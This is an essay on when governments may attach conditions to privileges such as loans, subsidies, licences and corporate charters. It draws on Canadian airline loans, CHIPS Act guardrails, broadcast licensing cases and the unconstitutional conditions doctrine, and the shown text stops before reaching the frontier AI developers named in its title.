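# Stricter Regulation of Firms That Receive Government Privileges, and What It Means for Frontier AI Developers

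## What firms receive from the state, and what a condition is

A state-conferred privilege is a benefit or protection that a firm has only because a government granted it, such as an exclusive franchise, a subsidy, a contract or a limit on what injured people can recover in court. Governments often ask for something in return that competitors without the privilege do not owe. Lawyers and political philosophers disagree about when this is justified. The question comes up with airlines, banks and chipmakers, and lately with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

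Fuel prices rose steeply in 2026, and by mid-September a Canadian federal lender had approved C$376 million in repayable loans to the airlines Flair, Porter and Air Transat, including C$76 million for Flair (Silvestre, 2026, *WestJet criticizes government's $376M bailout for Flair, Porter, and Air Transat*). WestJet, another Canadian airline, is not among the three, and its spokesperson had said in June that the company "strongly opposes" the loans (Van Dyk, 2026, *WestJet 'strongly opposes' Ottawa's loan proposal amid rising fuel costs*). Under the terms the government first announced, each airline could borrow up to C$150 million over four years at a rate below what a commercial lender would charge. In return, borrowers would have to maintain their Canadian operations, protect jobs, make "Buy Canadian" commitments, restrict dividends and accept limits on executive pay (View from the Wing,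 an airline blog, *Canada Offers Airlines A Fuel Bailout With Tax Breaks And Subsidized Loans*).

Because Flair has a government loan, its owners may have to forgo a dividend that WestJet's owners are free to take. Ottawa can require both airlines to fly airworthy planes without lending them money, but the loan raises the question of what it may demand of Flair alone. Many people would find a pay limit reasonable while public money is at risk, but few would say the same of a promise never to criticise the transport minister. The hard cases lie between those two, and sorting them requires defining some terms.

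### Six kinds of privilege

In *The New Property* (1964), Yale law professor Charles Reich drew up the classic inventory of what government gives out. He described government as a "gigantic syphon" that draws in revenue and pours out wealth, and he sorted that wealth by type. Four of the six kinds below follow his list, and the other two, the liability cap and preemption, are additions.

An **exclusive franchise** is a right to trade that the state gives to a limited number of holders. Reich's example is the New York taxi medallion. The city charged a medallion's holder about $200 a year and had issued no new transferable medallions since 1937. By 1961, they sold for $21,000 to $23,000. The city spent nothing to create this value, which came from scarcity and was paid for by passengers and would-be drivers.

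A **permissive licence** also lets its holder do something the law otherwise forbids, but anyone who meets the standard can get one. Medical licences are the familiar example, and Reich also mentions licences to guide hunters through the woods. Besides permission, the holder gains whatever protection comes from keeping out unqualified competitors.

Through a **subsidy or loan**, the state gives a firm money or lends it money at a below-market rate. Reich also counted the use of public resources, such as grazing land at nominal rents or free broadcast spectrum, and thought it was often equivalent to a subsidy.

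A **contract** makes the state a customer. Reich wrote that defence contracts "often resemble subsidies", since a firm could hardly lose money on them. American civil rights law nonetheless distinguishes buying from assisting. In its manual on Title VI, the 1964 statute against race discrimination in federally assisted programmes, the Justice Department takes the position that a procurement contract does not bring a firm under the statute, and cites a 1990 ruling about Xerox's sales to the Army. But a private physiotherapy clinic that takes Medicare and Medicaid payments counts as a recipient of assistance and falls under the parallel rules on disability, even though the government is also paying it for work, according to Justia's summary of *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller, P.L.L.C.* (2022).

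A **liability cap** is a legal maximum on the damages a firm can be made to pay. **Preemption** occurs when federal law displaces state law. It helps a firm when the state law was stricter or when following fifty sets of rules would cost more than following one.

| Privilege | What the state gives | Who bears the cost | How the state can withdraw it | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive franchise | Protection from competitors | Customers, and firms shut out of the trade | Revoke it, let it expire, or issue more of them | New York taxi medallion |
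| Permissive licence | Permission to do what the law otherwise forbids | Applicants who fail, and customers who pay for compliance | Suspend or revoke it, usually after a hearing | Medical licence |
| Subsidy or loan | Money, or credit below the market rate | Taxpayers, and sometimes unaided rivals | Stop paying, or reclaim what it has paid | US grants for chip factories |
| Contract | Revenue in exchange for goods or services | Taxpayers, who get the goods | Terminate, decline to renew, or bar the firm from bidding | Defence procurement |
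| Liability cap | Relief from damages above a set sum | Injured people, or taxpayers if the state steps in | Amend or repeal the statute, normally for future accidents only | Nuclear plant operators under the Price-Anderson Act |
| Preemption | Freedom from state rules | States, and residents who lose the protection of state law | Repeal the federal provision | US airlines, whose fares and routes states may not regulate |

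Subsidies and contracts appear in a budget, which a legislature has to review every year or so. Franchises, liability caps and preemption are mostly left out of budgets, and the people who bear their cost may never learn that they do. Ending one of these privileges takes a deliberate act, which the holder has a strong incentive to fight.

### Selective and general benefits

A **selective benefit** goes to particular firms or one industry, while a **general benefit**, such as courts, roads or the option to incorporate, is open to every firm on the same terms. The distinction depends partly on who is comparing. Alongside the loans, Canada suspended its fuel excise tax from 20 April to 7 September 2026, which saved airlines 4 Canadian cents a litre. For Flair and WestJet, this is a general benefit relative to each other, because both buy fuel and get the relief. A business that burns no fuel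 could fairly call it selective. Whether general benefits can create special duties is a separate dispute.

Selective benefits, unlike general ones, put unaided rivals at a disadvantage. In April 2026 the Trump administration was discussing up to US$500 million in financing for Spirit, a struggling American airline. According to The Standard's *Trump administration nears US$500 million Spirit rescue as Iran fuel shock hits*, an industry source said that competing airlines privately opposed a bailout of just one carrier when all of them faced the same fuel bill. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected JetBlue and Frontier to ask for money next if Spirit got any. Reich had likewise observed sixty years earlier that once the state subsidises one form of transport, the others may have to seek subsidies too. Conditions can therefore protect rivals as well as taxpayers. A limit on dividends makes it harder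 for the aided firm to pass the advantage straight to its shareholders, but doesn't stop it from using cheap credit to undercut rivals such as WestJet on fares.

### Conditions and general regulation

A **condition**, such as Flair's pay limits, is a duty that a firm must accept to get or keep a benefit, and can avoid by declining the benefit. **General regulation**, such as airworthiness rules, imposes duties on everyone who does a certain thing, whether or not the state has helped them.

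The difference matters in US law, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026) shows. Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, alleged that Louisiana prison officers shaved his head after he handed them a copy of a court ruling against the practice. The state's prison system had accepted federal money and agreed in exchange to respect prisoners' religious exercise and to answer certain lawsuits. Landor sued the officers personally and lost, six votes to three, because they had not agreed to those terms themselves. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, contrasted two federal powers. When Congress requires airlines to hold certificates, it uses its power to regulate interstate commerce and can enforce the rule with penalties whether or not the airlines agree. When it attaches terms to a grant, it "must rely on consent".

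Landor's case concerned prison staff, but the consent rule also covers companies that take federal money. The usual penalty for breaking a condition is therefore financial. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) describes responses ranging from a notice and a chance to correct the problem, to recovery of the money, to exclusion from future funding. Anything further, such as a private lawsuit for damages, requires clear warning and the recipient's agreement. Samuel Bagenstos, whose work the dissent quoted, rejects the idea that a spending statute is just a contract, calling it an "extreme theory" in Michigan Law's *5Qs Samuel Bagenstos Spending Clause and Being Cited SCOTUS Dissent*. He objects to letting people who work for a recipient escape the terms that the recipient accepted.

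Congress can usually regulate commercial firms directly as well as through conditions on government loans, since most of what they do is interstate commerce. For example, it could try to limit executive pay at every airline. Limiting pay only at airlines that borrow from the government is a political choice, and often easier to pass.

American grants for semiconductor factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 come with a condition. Under the rule announced in the Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*, a recipient may not materially expand chip-making capacity in a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) for ten years. If it does, the government can claw back the whole award with interest, according to *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* by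 the law firm Crowell & Moring. The rule works through an agreement that each recipient signs, so a chipmaker that never applies for a grant has no obligations under it. Export controls, which are general regulation, still apply to that company in full.

Firms sometimes step back from state support. In December 2024, Microchip Technology's chief executive paused negotiations for US$162 million under the programme, making it the first company known to have stepped back, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The reported reasons were commercial, as Microchip was furloughing workers and planning to close a factory. A healthier firm may decide that the money isn't worth the conditions. According to View from the Wing, Air Canada was in that position, with C$7.5 billion of liquidity at the end of 2025 and at most C$150 million on offer.

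Conditions can also end when a firm leaves the programme that imposed them. In 2012 the US Treasury froze the pay of the chief executives of AIG, Ally Financial and General Motors, which all still held money from the bank and car-maker rescue of 2008–09. Four other companies had left the programme by then, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AIG, Ally and GM CEO pay frozen at 2011 levels* (2012). The pay limits were substantial. In an earlier round of pay rulings, the Treasury said that its pay overseer had held base salaries to $500,000 or less for more than 90 percent of the employees under review.

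Licences fit the definition awkwardly. A doctor can avoid the terms of a medical licence by declining it, but then she cannot practise medicine. When declining a benefit means leaving the trade, its conditions work much like general regulation, and it makes sense to judge them that way, whatever their legal form.

### The baseline problem

Judging whether the state has given a firm something or taken something away requires a **baseline** to compare against. The baseline is obvious for cash but not for tax.

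Suppose a private school finishes the year with a surplus of $1 million, which would ordinarily be taxed at 21 percent. Because the school is exempt, it keeps the $210,000 it would have owed. The exemption can be described in two ways, though the school's bank balance is the same under both. If the starting point is that everyone with a surplus pays tax, the state has given the school $210,000 at the expense of other taxpayers, but if the surplus belonged to the school all along, the state has only refrained from taking that money.

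American judges have split on whether a tax exemption counts as financial assistance from the government. Title IX, a 1972 statute, forbids sex discrimination in education programmes "receiving Federal financial assistance". A student who alleged that she had suffered sexual harassment and assault at Concordia Preparatory School in Maryland argued that the school's tax exemption was such assistance. The trial judge agreed. Faegre Drinker (2024) counted eight federal district courts that had by then faced the question, and they had divided four to four. The disagreement goes back further. Clark Hill's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Contours of Laws Applicable to Tax Exempt Entities* contrasts a 1972 decision, which treated help through the tax system as assistance under the race discrimination statute, with a 2001 decision that reached the opposite conclusion under Title IX.

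On appeal, the Fourth Circuit sided with the school. Its opinion, *Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School Association* (2024, on Justia), lays out both baselines. The student's lawyers pointed to the deduction that donors get. A donor taxed at 20 percent needs $125 of income to give $100 without the deduction, but only $100 with it, so the school can expect larger gifts. The judges replied that no federal money changes hands and that an exemption withholds a burden. They also acknowledged older Supreme Court language contrary to their view, which described exemptions as "like cash subsidies" and other taxpayers as indirect donors.

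The court decided only what a phrase in one statute means. In a footnote, it left open whether the tax authorities could make compliance with Title IX a condition of the exemption. Under either reading of the phrase, the answer to whether the school is better off at someone else's expense is the same, so the statute's wording matters little to a philosopher who thinks duties follow from benefits. With liability caps, it is even harder to say whether the firm has received a benefit. A cap takes something from injured people and gives it to the firm if they have a prior right to full compensation. But if the legislature sets the level of liability in the first place, a cap is just one of the levels it could choose, and the firm has received nothing for which it owes something in return.

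### Three questions about any condition

Arguments about conditions often conflate three questions: whether the state has legal authority to impose the condition, whether the condition is fair to the firm, and whether it is good policy. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others.

The legal authority to impose a condition depends on who is acting and under what power. In the United States, a federal agency that adds a term Congress never authorised may lose in court, however sensible the term is. A condition can also be lawful and still hard on the firm. An airline days from insolvency, for example, could agree to almost any terms. The Supreme Court forbids Congress to coerce states through funding, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some lower courts doubt whether private recipients get the same protection.

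The fairness of a condition depends on how real the firm's choice was, how heavy the burden is relative to the benefit, and whether the firm knew the terms before it came to depend on the money. Reich thought that dependence was the central problem, and that a business finds it as hard to give up government help as a person finds it to live on a reduced income.

During the pandemic, the US Treasury took warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, from major airlines as part of a US$54 billion support programme. This was lawful and is hard to call unfair, but good policy depends on results. Selling the warrants eventually brought in US$556.7 million, about 1 percent of the programme's total.

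### Older law and the main views

The two oldest models of special duty differ in where the duty came from. In 1600 Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for fifteen years. The company's obligations came with the grant, which the Crown could refuse to renew. English judges required people in the common callings, such as innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers, to take any customer who could pay, at a reasonable price. A ferryman often held an exclusive right to his crossing, but an innkeeper owed the duty without any monopoly from the Crown, because he had opened his house to the public and travellers at nightfall had nowhere else to go.

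Modern views divide along similar lines. The most permissive view is that a government free to refuse a benefit may grant it on any terms it likes, and some have extended this even to corporate charters. Critics reply that a condition must serve the purpose of the benefit and may not require the recipient to give up constitutional rights. Others argue from reciprocity that a firm that gains from public support owes the public something in return, even if no agreement requires it. Another view, descended from the innkeeper cases, bases special duties on a firm's market power and the public's dependence on it, so it hardly matters whether the state ever helped the firm. Sceptics answer that most companies have paid for what they get through taxes and prices, and owe no more than the general law requires of everybody.

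## The view that a state may attach terms to whatever it may refuse

A government that lends money to an airline could have refused to lend it. The most permissive view of conditions on government benefits starts from this fact. Lawyers often summarize the view by saying that the greater power to refuse a benefit includes the lesser power to grant it on terms. The argument has four steps, where X stands for any benefit.

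1. The state has no duty to grant X to the firm.
2. Refusing X would therefore wrong no one.
3. Offering X on terms leaves the firm no worse off than a refusal would, because the firm can turn the offer down.
4. So the terms wrong no one.

The last step also assumes that if one option is permissible, any other option that leaves the firm no worse off is permissible too. Defenders usually leave this premise unstated. Even with it, the argument shows only that the state does not wrong the firm. If the Canadian government lent to an airline on condition that it stop flying to a small town, the town might have a good complaint even if the airline had none.

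The first two steps also fail for some benefits. A board that refuses a medical licence to a qualified doctor wrongs her. A public lender that turns down an airline because of its owner's religion wrongs the owner, even though the lender was free to make no loans at all. So "may refuse" has to mean that the state may refuse this particular firm for this particular reason.

### Holmes and the policeman

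The best-known statement of the view is Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion in *McAuliffe v. Mayor & Bd. of Aldermen* (1892). The mayor of New Bedford, Massachusetts, had removed John McAuliffe, a policeman, for breaking a rule against soliciting money for political purposes. McAuliffe asked the state's highest court for his job back, arguing that the rule violated his right to express political opinions. Holmes replied that McAuliffe might have a constitutional right to talk politics but had "no constitutional right to be a policeman". He added that most employees agree to give up some free speech, along with the right to be idle, when they take a job, and that McAuliffe had taken the post on the terms the city offered.

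Holmes claimed less than the famous line suggests. He wrote that the city could impose "any reasonable condition", and he thought this one was reasonable, though he doubted that a court could review whether it was. The city also could not dismiss McAuliffe at will, because under an 1890 statute officers served "during good behavior" and the mayor could remove them only for cause and after a hearing. Holmes held that the city could make obedience to the rule part of good behaviour.

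Three years later he applied similar reasoning to public land. William Davis had given a speech on Boston Common without the mayor's permit, and in *Commonwealth v. Davis* the same court unanimously upheld his conviction, according to the casebook editors Gillman, Graber and Whittington. Holmes reasoned that a legislature that could close the Common could also take the smaller step of limiting what people did there, much as a householder may forbid speeches in his house. The narrow view of public employees' rights lasted until the 1960s, when the US Supreme Court began to give those rights more protection, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McAuliffe v. Mayor of New Bedford (Mass.)*.

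### The argument at full strength

A company is usually better placed to refuse than McAuliffe was. Its lawyers and accountants can estimate what the terms would cost, and if that exceeds the value of the benefit, the company can decline it, as Air Canada could. Companies also trade away legal rights all the time. A firm that settles a lawsuit gives up a trial, and a supplier that signs a confidentiality agreement gives up some freedom to speak. Commercial banks routinely restrict the dividends of companies that borrow from them. If a private lender may do that to protect its shareholders, it seems a public lender may do the same to protect taxpayers, who had no choice about putting up the money.

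A defender can also argue that forbidding the terms can hurt the firm they bind. Suppose Ottawa will lend to Flair only if Flair protects jobs. If a judge strikes out the job term, Ottawa won't lend, and Flair loses a loan it was willing to accept with the term attached. Anyone who objects to the term on Flair's behalf has to explain how losing the loan helps Flair.

This defence works only if the government would have refused the loan without the term. If Ottawa would have made the loan anyway because it feared losing the airline, then removing the term leaves Flair with the money and no burden. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the government would have refused, and officials have an obvious reason to say that they would have.

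The comparison with a householder or a bank has limits too. A borrower who dislikes one bank's terms can try another, but a broadcaster who dislikes the government's terms for a frequency can't get one elsewhere. The state also raises its money by taxing people, including the firms that decline its offers, so WestJet's taxes help pay for loans to its competitors.

### Corporate charters

States once applied the same reasoning to the creation of companies. A corporation is a legal person that can own property and make contracts in its own name, and for most of history its founders needed the state's permission to create one. *Political theories of the business corporation* (Claassen, 2022) traces this requirement to Roman law. Governments chartered trading companies such as the East India Company, and later companies for canals, bridges, banking and insurance. People generally understood that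 a chartered company had to serve some public interest. Adam Smith thought that only banking, insurance, canals and waterworks met his tests for the privilege, according to The Hedgehog Review (2019). The same article quotes the first American treatise on corporate law, from 1832, which called it a "tacit condition" of every charter that the company pursue the purpose for which the state created it. Scholars call this view the concession theory of the corporation.

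In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state could add terms to a charter after granting it. George III had chartered the college in 1769, and in 1816 the New Hampshire legislature enlarged its board of trustees and put the college under state supervision. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the college, holding that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. He ruled this way even though he described a corporation as an "artificial being" and a "mere creature of law", which could suggest that the law may treat corporations however it likes.

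Justice Joseph Story, agreeing with the result, pointed out that a legislature could keep the power to amend a charter by reserving it when granting the charter. States followed his suggestion, writing reservation clauses into individual charters and later into general statutes and state constitutions, so that anyone forming a company had notice that the terms might change. Because a state could refuse a charter, it had wide control over the original terms, but it could impose new ones later only if it had reserved the power to do so.

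In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), a bank chartered in Georgia had bought bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay, in Alabama. Earle refused to pay on them, arguing that a Georgia corporation had no power to make contracts in Alabama. Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted much of his premise. He wrote that a corporation lives in the state that created it, and that Alabama could have kept the bank out. But Alabama had not done so, and Taney held that courts should presume permission from a state's silence. The bank won, but every state remained free to exclude companies from elsewhere. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Court reasoned that because Virginia could exclude out-of-state insurers entirely, it could require them to deposit bonds with its treasurer before they sold a policy.

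### Ciepley's revival of the concession theory

In the nineteenth century, most countries passed general incorporation laws, under which anyone who completed the formalities could form a company. Officials stopped asking whether a new company served the public. Claassen explains that this seemed to many critics to refute the concession theory, because a concession is an exception made for a few and incorporation was now open to all.

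In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), the political scientist David Ciepley argues that companies still depend on a government grant for their standing as legal persons towards outsiders and for their boards' authority inside the company. The protection of company assets from shareholders' creditors shows why a grant is necessary. When a shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares, but they cannot seize the company's machines. The state provides this protection by statute, whereas business partners who wanted it by contract would need the agreement of everyone who might ever lend to any of them.

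Ciepley traces the board's authority to a similar source, the corporate charter. Shareholders own shares, while the company itself owns the factory, so managers do not run the factory as agents of human owners. He calls corporations "franchise governments". They are neither simply private nor simply public, because government supplies their powers but private people organise and finance them. His later essay, *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, stresses that this account covers much of the economy, since corporations own most of the means of production. He regards business incorporation as a state programme for economic growth, and therefore thinks the state may hold companies to a public purpose.

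In *The Corporation's Governmental Provenance and Its Significance*, the philosopher Abraham Singer (2018) accepts that corporations cannot exist without government but denies that anything special follows from this, because markets and contracts need government too. A sole trader who never incorporates still relies on courts to enforce her contracts. In Singer's view, public institutions have some justification for rearranging her activities as well as a corporation's.

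The objection is a good one, and later versions of the theory partly accept it. Claassen concedes that states also create property law without demanding a favour in return, and puts more weight on whether companies actually contribute to economic development, broadly understood. *The Making of Corporate Legal Concession Theory* proposes weighing each company's benefits to society against the harm it causes, and asking more in return from those that cause more harm. Both proposals are more plausible than an appeal to origins, but they justify demands on companies mainly by benefit or harm, and rely very little on the state's old freedom to refuse a charter.

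Under general incorporation, the greater power becomes the power to abolish the corporate form for everyone, so on the permissive view a legislature may attach terms to the form for everyone. That would justify stricter law for corporations than for partnerships, but not stricter law for one corporation than for another with the same kind of charter. To justify singling out a company, the state would have to point to a further benefit that the company receives and other corporations do not.

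### Broadcast licences

A broadcast licence is a benefit of that kind. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the early history in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). A 1912 statute required radio stations to hold a licence, but courts read it as giving the Secretary of Commerce no power to refuse one or to keep a station on its assigned frequency. By November 1925, almost 600 stations filled every channel in the standard band and 175 more applicants were waiting. In July 1926 the Secretary stopped trying to regulate. Almost 200 new stations had gone on the air by February 1927, using any frequency they liked, and listeners could hear none of them clearly.

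Congress responded in 1927 by creating a commission that chose among applicants according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), works under a 1934 statute that gives a licence holder no right "beyond the terms, conditions, and periods of the license". The national networks' contracts restricted local stations, and the FCC used its power over the stations' licences to regulate the networks indirectly. For example, it announced that it would refuse a licence to any station whose network contract hindered it from setting its own advertising rates for programmes other than the network's.

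NBC argued that the FCC could only keep stations from interfering with each other's signals. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that two applicants for the last frequency in a town might be equally solvent and competent, and the FCC could not choose between them without considering the service each would provide. NBC also claimed that the rules abridged its freedom of speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that, if they did, the FCC would violate the Constitution every time it turned down an applicant, because radio "inherently is not available to all". He added that the case would be wholly different if the FCC chose among applicants by their political views.

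The U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) describes the duties broadcasters had acquired over time about what they put on air. Under the fairness doctrine, a station had to give adequate coverage to public issues and represent opposing views accurately. It had to pay for this coverage if no sponsor would, and find a suitable programme if nobody else supplied one. When a broadcast on a controversial issue attacked someone's honesty or character, the station had a week to notify the person, send a script, tape or summary, and offer a chance to reply on air. The FCC exempted newscasts and attacks on foreign public figures from this rule. A station that endorsed a political candidate in an editorial had to notify the candidate's opponents, normally within 24 hours, and offer them air time.

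The case began with a fifteen-minute programme on WGCB, a Pennsylvania radio station, in November 1964. The Reverend Billy James Hargis told listeners that the journalist Fred Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges, had worked for a publication with communist links, and had written a book to "smear and destroy" the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him time whether or not he paid. The Supreme Court upheld the order, holding that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters, who held a licence to use "a scarce resource which is denied to others".

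The scarcity reasoning is better than the greater-power argument, which would let the state attach any terms to a licence, whatever its grounds for being able to refuse one. In the broadcasting cases, the state has stopped everyone else from using a frequency so that one station can be heard. The people it has silenced have a claim to some of the airtime, and requiring the station to let them reply meets that claim. Scarcity would not justify requiring station owners to support the government's foreign policy, for example.

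But this reasoning holds only while frequencies are scarce. The economist Ronald Coase objected in 1959 that almost everything is scarce, including newsprint, and that the chaos of the 1920s came from the lack of property rights in frequencies. The Court in *Red Lion* answered only that scarcity had not entirely ended. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. Shapiro, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, writes that as technology weakened the scarcity rationale, the Court turned to another, the intrusion of broadcasts into the home. The FCC repealed the fairness doctrine in 1987 (Wilson, 2022).

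### Federal money and the drinking age

Conditions on spending extend the argument, because they can reach conduct that the government may have no power to regulate directly. In 1984, Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let nineteen-year-olds buy low-alcohol beer, sued. The amendment that ended Prohibition gives states broad control over alcohol, and Congress arguably could not have set a national drinking age directly.

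In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition 7–2 without settling that question. South Dakota could keep its drinking age and give up a small share of its highway money, a choice that Chief Justice William Rehnquist called "relatively mild encouragement". He also listed limits on such conditions, including a requirement that they relate to the purpose of the spending.

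The case exposes a weakness in the slogan, because the supposedly lesser power did something that the greater power could not. If Congress had refused highway money to every state, it would have had no influence over anyone's drinking age. It gained that influence by offering the money and withholding part of it from states that did not comply. A right to refuse a benefit therefore does not by itself establish a right to use that benefit to change behaviour. The permissive view depends on its third step, the claim that the offer leaves the recipient no worse off.

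### Can an offer leave a firm worse off?

Suppose two similar airlines each earn $10 million a year. The government offers each of them an annual subsidy of $4 million, on terms that cost $3 million a year to meet. An airline that accepts alone makes $1 million on the deal and uses the subsidy to undercut its rival, which brings in another $2 million. The rival loses $5 million in passengers and fare cuts. If both accept, competition forces them to pass the whole subsidy on to passengers, and each still has to pay for the terms. One airline's annual profit then looks like this:

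| | Rival accepts | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline accepts** | $7 million | $13 million |
| **Airline declines** | $5 million | $10 million |

Each airline does better by accepting, whatever the other does. So both sign, freely and with good advice, and each ends up with $7 million, $3 million less than if the government had offered nothing. The third step is true if "refusal" means that this airline goes without while its rival takes the money, but false if it means that the government keeps the money.

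A defender can reply that no company has a right to be spared subsidised competition, and that passengers are enjoying cheaper flights. Both points may be right, but a defender who makes this reply gives up the third step, by admitting that the airline is worse off and arguing that the loss does not wrong it. The defender then has to show this from what governments owe to competing firms, and can no longer rely on the freedom to decline. The example also depends on strong competition, because if the airlines could keep most of the subsidy, both would be better off.

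Timing can produce the same result without any rival. Suppose a broadcaster spends $5 million building a station that she expects to earn $8 million over its life, after running costs. If she lost her licence, she could sell the equipment for $1 million. Before building, she would reject any terms that cost more than $3 million. Once the station is built, she will accept terms costing almost $7 million, because closing would bring in only $1 million. If the regulator now adds terms costing $6 million, she accepts them and loses $3 million overall. That is better than the $4 million she would lose by closing, but worse than never having applied. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

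The usual answer is that the investor had notice. Broadcasters could read in the 1934 statute that a licence gave them nothing beyond its terms and period, and companies could read in reservation clauses that their charters might change. Notice weakens the complaint, since an investor who knows the risk can demand a higher return or stay away. It is a weaker answer when the government may change any term at any time, because nobody can price that risk. Such uncertainty also hurts the public, which gets fewer stations or has to offer more to attract them.

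The Canadian airline loans do well on timing, because the government announced the main terms before any airline borrowed. They do less well on competition, because Flair, Porter and Air Transat each had to decide whether to accept limits on dividends and pay, knowing that the other two might take the cheap credit.

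## The view that conditions must be limited by purpose and by rights

Many lawyers, both liberal and libertarian, hold that a condition should serve the purpose of the benefit, and that the state should not use benefits to get recipients to give up rights it could not take from them directly. They reject the permissive view because it does not distinguish between conditions that meet these tests and conditions that fail them. For example, the Canadian government might lend to an airline on condition that it limit its dividends, or on condition that it never criticise the transport minister. On the permissive view, both conditions are equally acceptable, because the airline could turn down either one and the government could have refused the loan.

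American judges enforce part of this view through the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which sometimes bars the government from requiring someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit it could have refused. Courts allow other bargains of this kind. For example, they routinely accept guilty pleas from defendants who give up a jury trial in exchange for a lighter sentence. The doctrine therefore needs a way to tell which bargains are wrong, and lawyers have disagreed about that for a century.

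### A haulier's choice in California

In the 1920s, Frost & Frost carried citrus fruit over California's highways under a single private contract. It was a private carrier, which could choose its customers. A common carrier, such as a railway, had to take anyone who would pay, at rates a regulator could fix. California's 1917 statute on motor transport covered only common carriers, but a 1919 amendment extended it to private carriers that drove fixed routes for pay, which then needed a certificate from the state's Railroad Commission that the public required their service. The Commission ordered Frost & Frost to stop because it had no certificate.

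California's highest court conceded that the state could not turn a private carrier into a common carrier just by passing a law. But it reasoned that the state could close its highways to commercial hauliers, so it could open them on whatever terms it liked. On this reasoning, the Frosts had to either accept the duties of a common carrier or stop hauling on the highways.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1926). Justice George Sutherland assumed for the sake of argument that California could have kept the Frosts off its roads. But he wrote that the case involved "two distinct powers". The state had no power to force common-carrier duties on a private firm, and its power to close a road did not give it one. The Frosts' only choice was "between the rock and the whirlpool". Sutherland wrote that if a state could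 demand the surrender of one constitutional right as a condition of its favour, it could demand the surrender of them all.

He also concluded that the statute did nothing to protect the highways and that its main purpose was evidently to shield common carriers from competition. The Commission's own lawyer had more or less said so, telling the Court that motor transport had bankrupted most of the country's short-line railways and that California's legislature had passed the 1917 statute at the short lines' request.

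Three justices dissented. Holmes, joined by Louis Brandeis, thought that the Court had only the certificate requirement before it, and that a state worried about crowded roads could decide how many hauliers should use them. Justice James McReynolds wrote that California could have allowed only common carriers to haul goods for pay on its roads without violating any federal law. Such a rule would have put the Frosts in the same position as the condition did.

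Sutherland did not answer this directly, but the purpose of the statute suggests a reply. A state may close a road for reasons to do with roads, such as wear or traffic. A truck does the same damage whether or not its owner picks his customers, so a rule against owners who do so is hard to defend as a highway rule, and the state's power to refuse use of the road never included refusing it for this reason. Sutherland also wrote the Court's later opinion in *Stephenson v. Binford* (1932), which upheld a Texas law regulating private hauliers and their rates. There he accepted that Texas was trying to conserve its highways.

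The right that the Frosts won matters little today. During the 1930s the Court stopped giving businesses strong protection against economic regulation, and a state can now usually control a haulier's prices by statute, without making it a condition of using the roads. The doctrine survives, but it protects a firm only where the firm has a constitutional right that courts still protect strongly, such as free speech or compensation for land the government takes.

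### Four accounts of what goes wrong

In *The New Property*, Charles Reich worried that people would lose their independence if they relied on pensions, licences and contracts that officials could withdraw at will. He thought that private property had once protected people who disagreed with the government, and that these benefits did not. One of his examples was Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant whom the United States deported in 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. The government then stopped his old-age pension, though he had paid into the system for years, and the Supreme Court allowed it. Reich's first principle was that government must have no power to "buy up" constitutional rights. He also wanted many of these benefits to become a kind of property, which officials could withdraw only for good reason and after a fair hearing.

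His argument fits a taxi driver with one medallion better than it fits a large company, which may have other customers and can afford to sue. It applies to companies most strongly when other people rely on their independence. For example, a newspaper group that needs a government loan to survive may be careful about what it prints, which harms its readers even if it doesn't harm its shareholders.

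Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, gave an economic account in *Unconstitutional Conditions, State Power, and the Limits of Consent* (1988), starting from the state's position as a monopolist. Suppose that access to the highway is worth $10,000 a year to a haulier and that his truck causes $1,000 of wear. A toll of $1,000 would cover the wear and leave him $9,000 better off. But because nobody else can sell him access to a highway, he would still consent if the state imposed terms that cost him $9,900, so his consent shows only that the terms leave him better off than having no access.

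The state can then pass the $8,900 it has extracted to a favoured group, such as the short-line railways. Firms will spend money lobbying for and against such transfers, which makes the public poorer. Epstein wanted citizens to share broadly in the gains from public assets, and he saw limits on conditions as a second-best way to stop factions from capturing those gains. He also recognised that people may each accept an offer that leaves them all worse off, as the two subsidised airlines did. His monopoly argument is weaker for loans, because a healthy airline can borrow from a bank.

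Kathleen Sullivan, then at Harvard Law School, argued in *Unconstitutional Conditions* (1989) that conditions should be judged by how they redistribute rights across society, not by whether a particular recipient felt coerced. Conditions can shift power from citizens to the state, favour some rights-holders over others, and leave people who depend on public benefits with fewer liberties than people who don't. A recipient's consent doesn't settle whether a condition is acceptable when other people have a stake in the right. If the government offered every company a small tax credit for staying silent about government policies, each company might be pleased with the deal, but the public would hear less criticism of the government.

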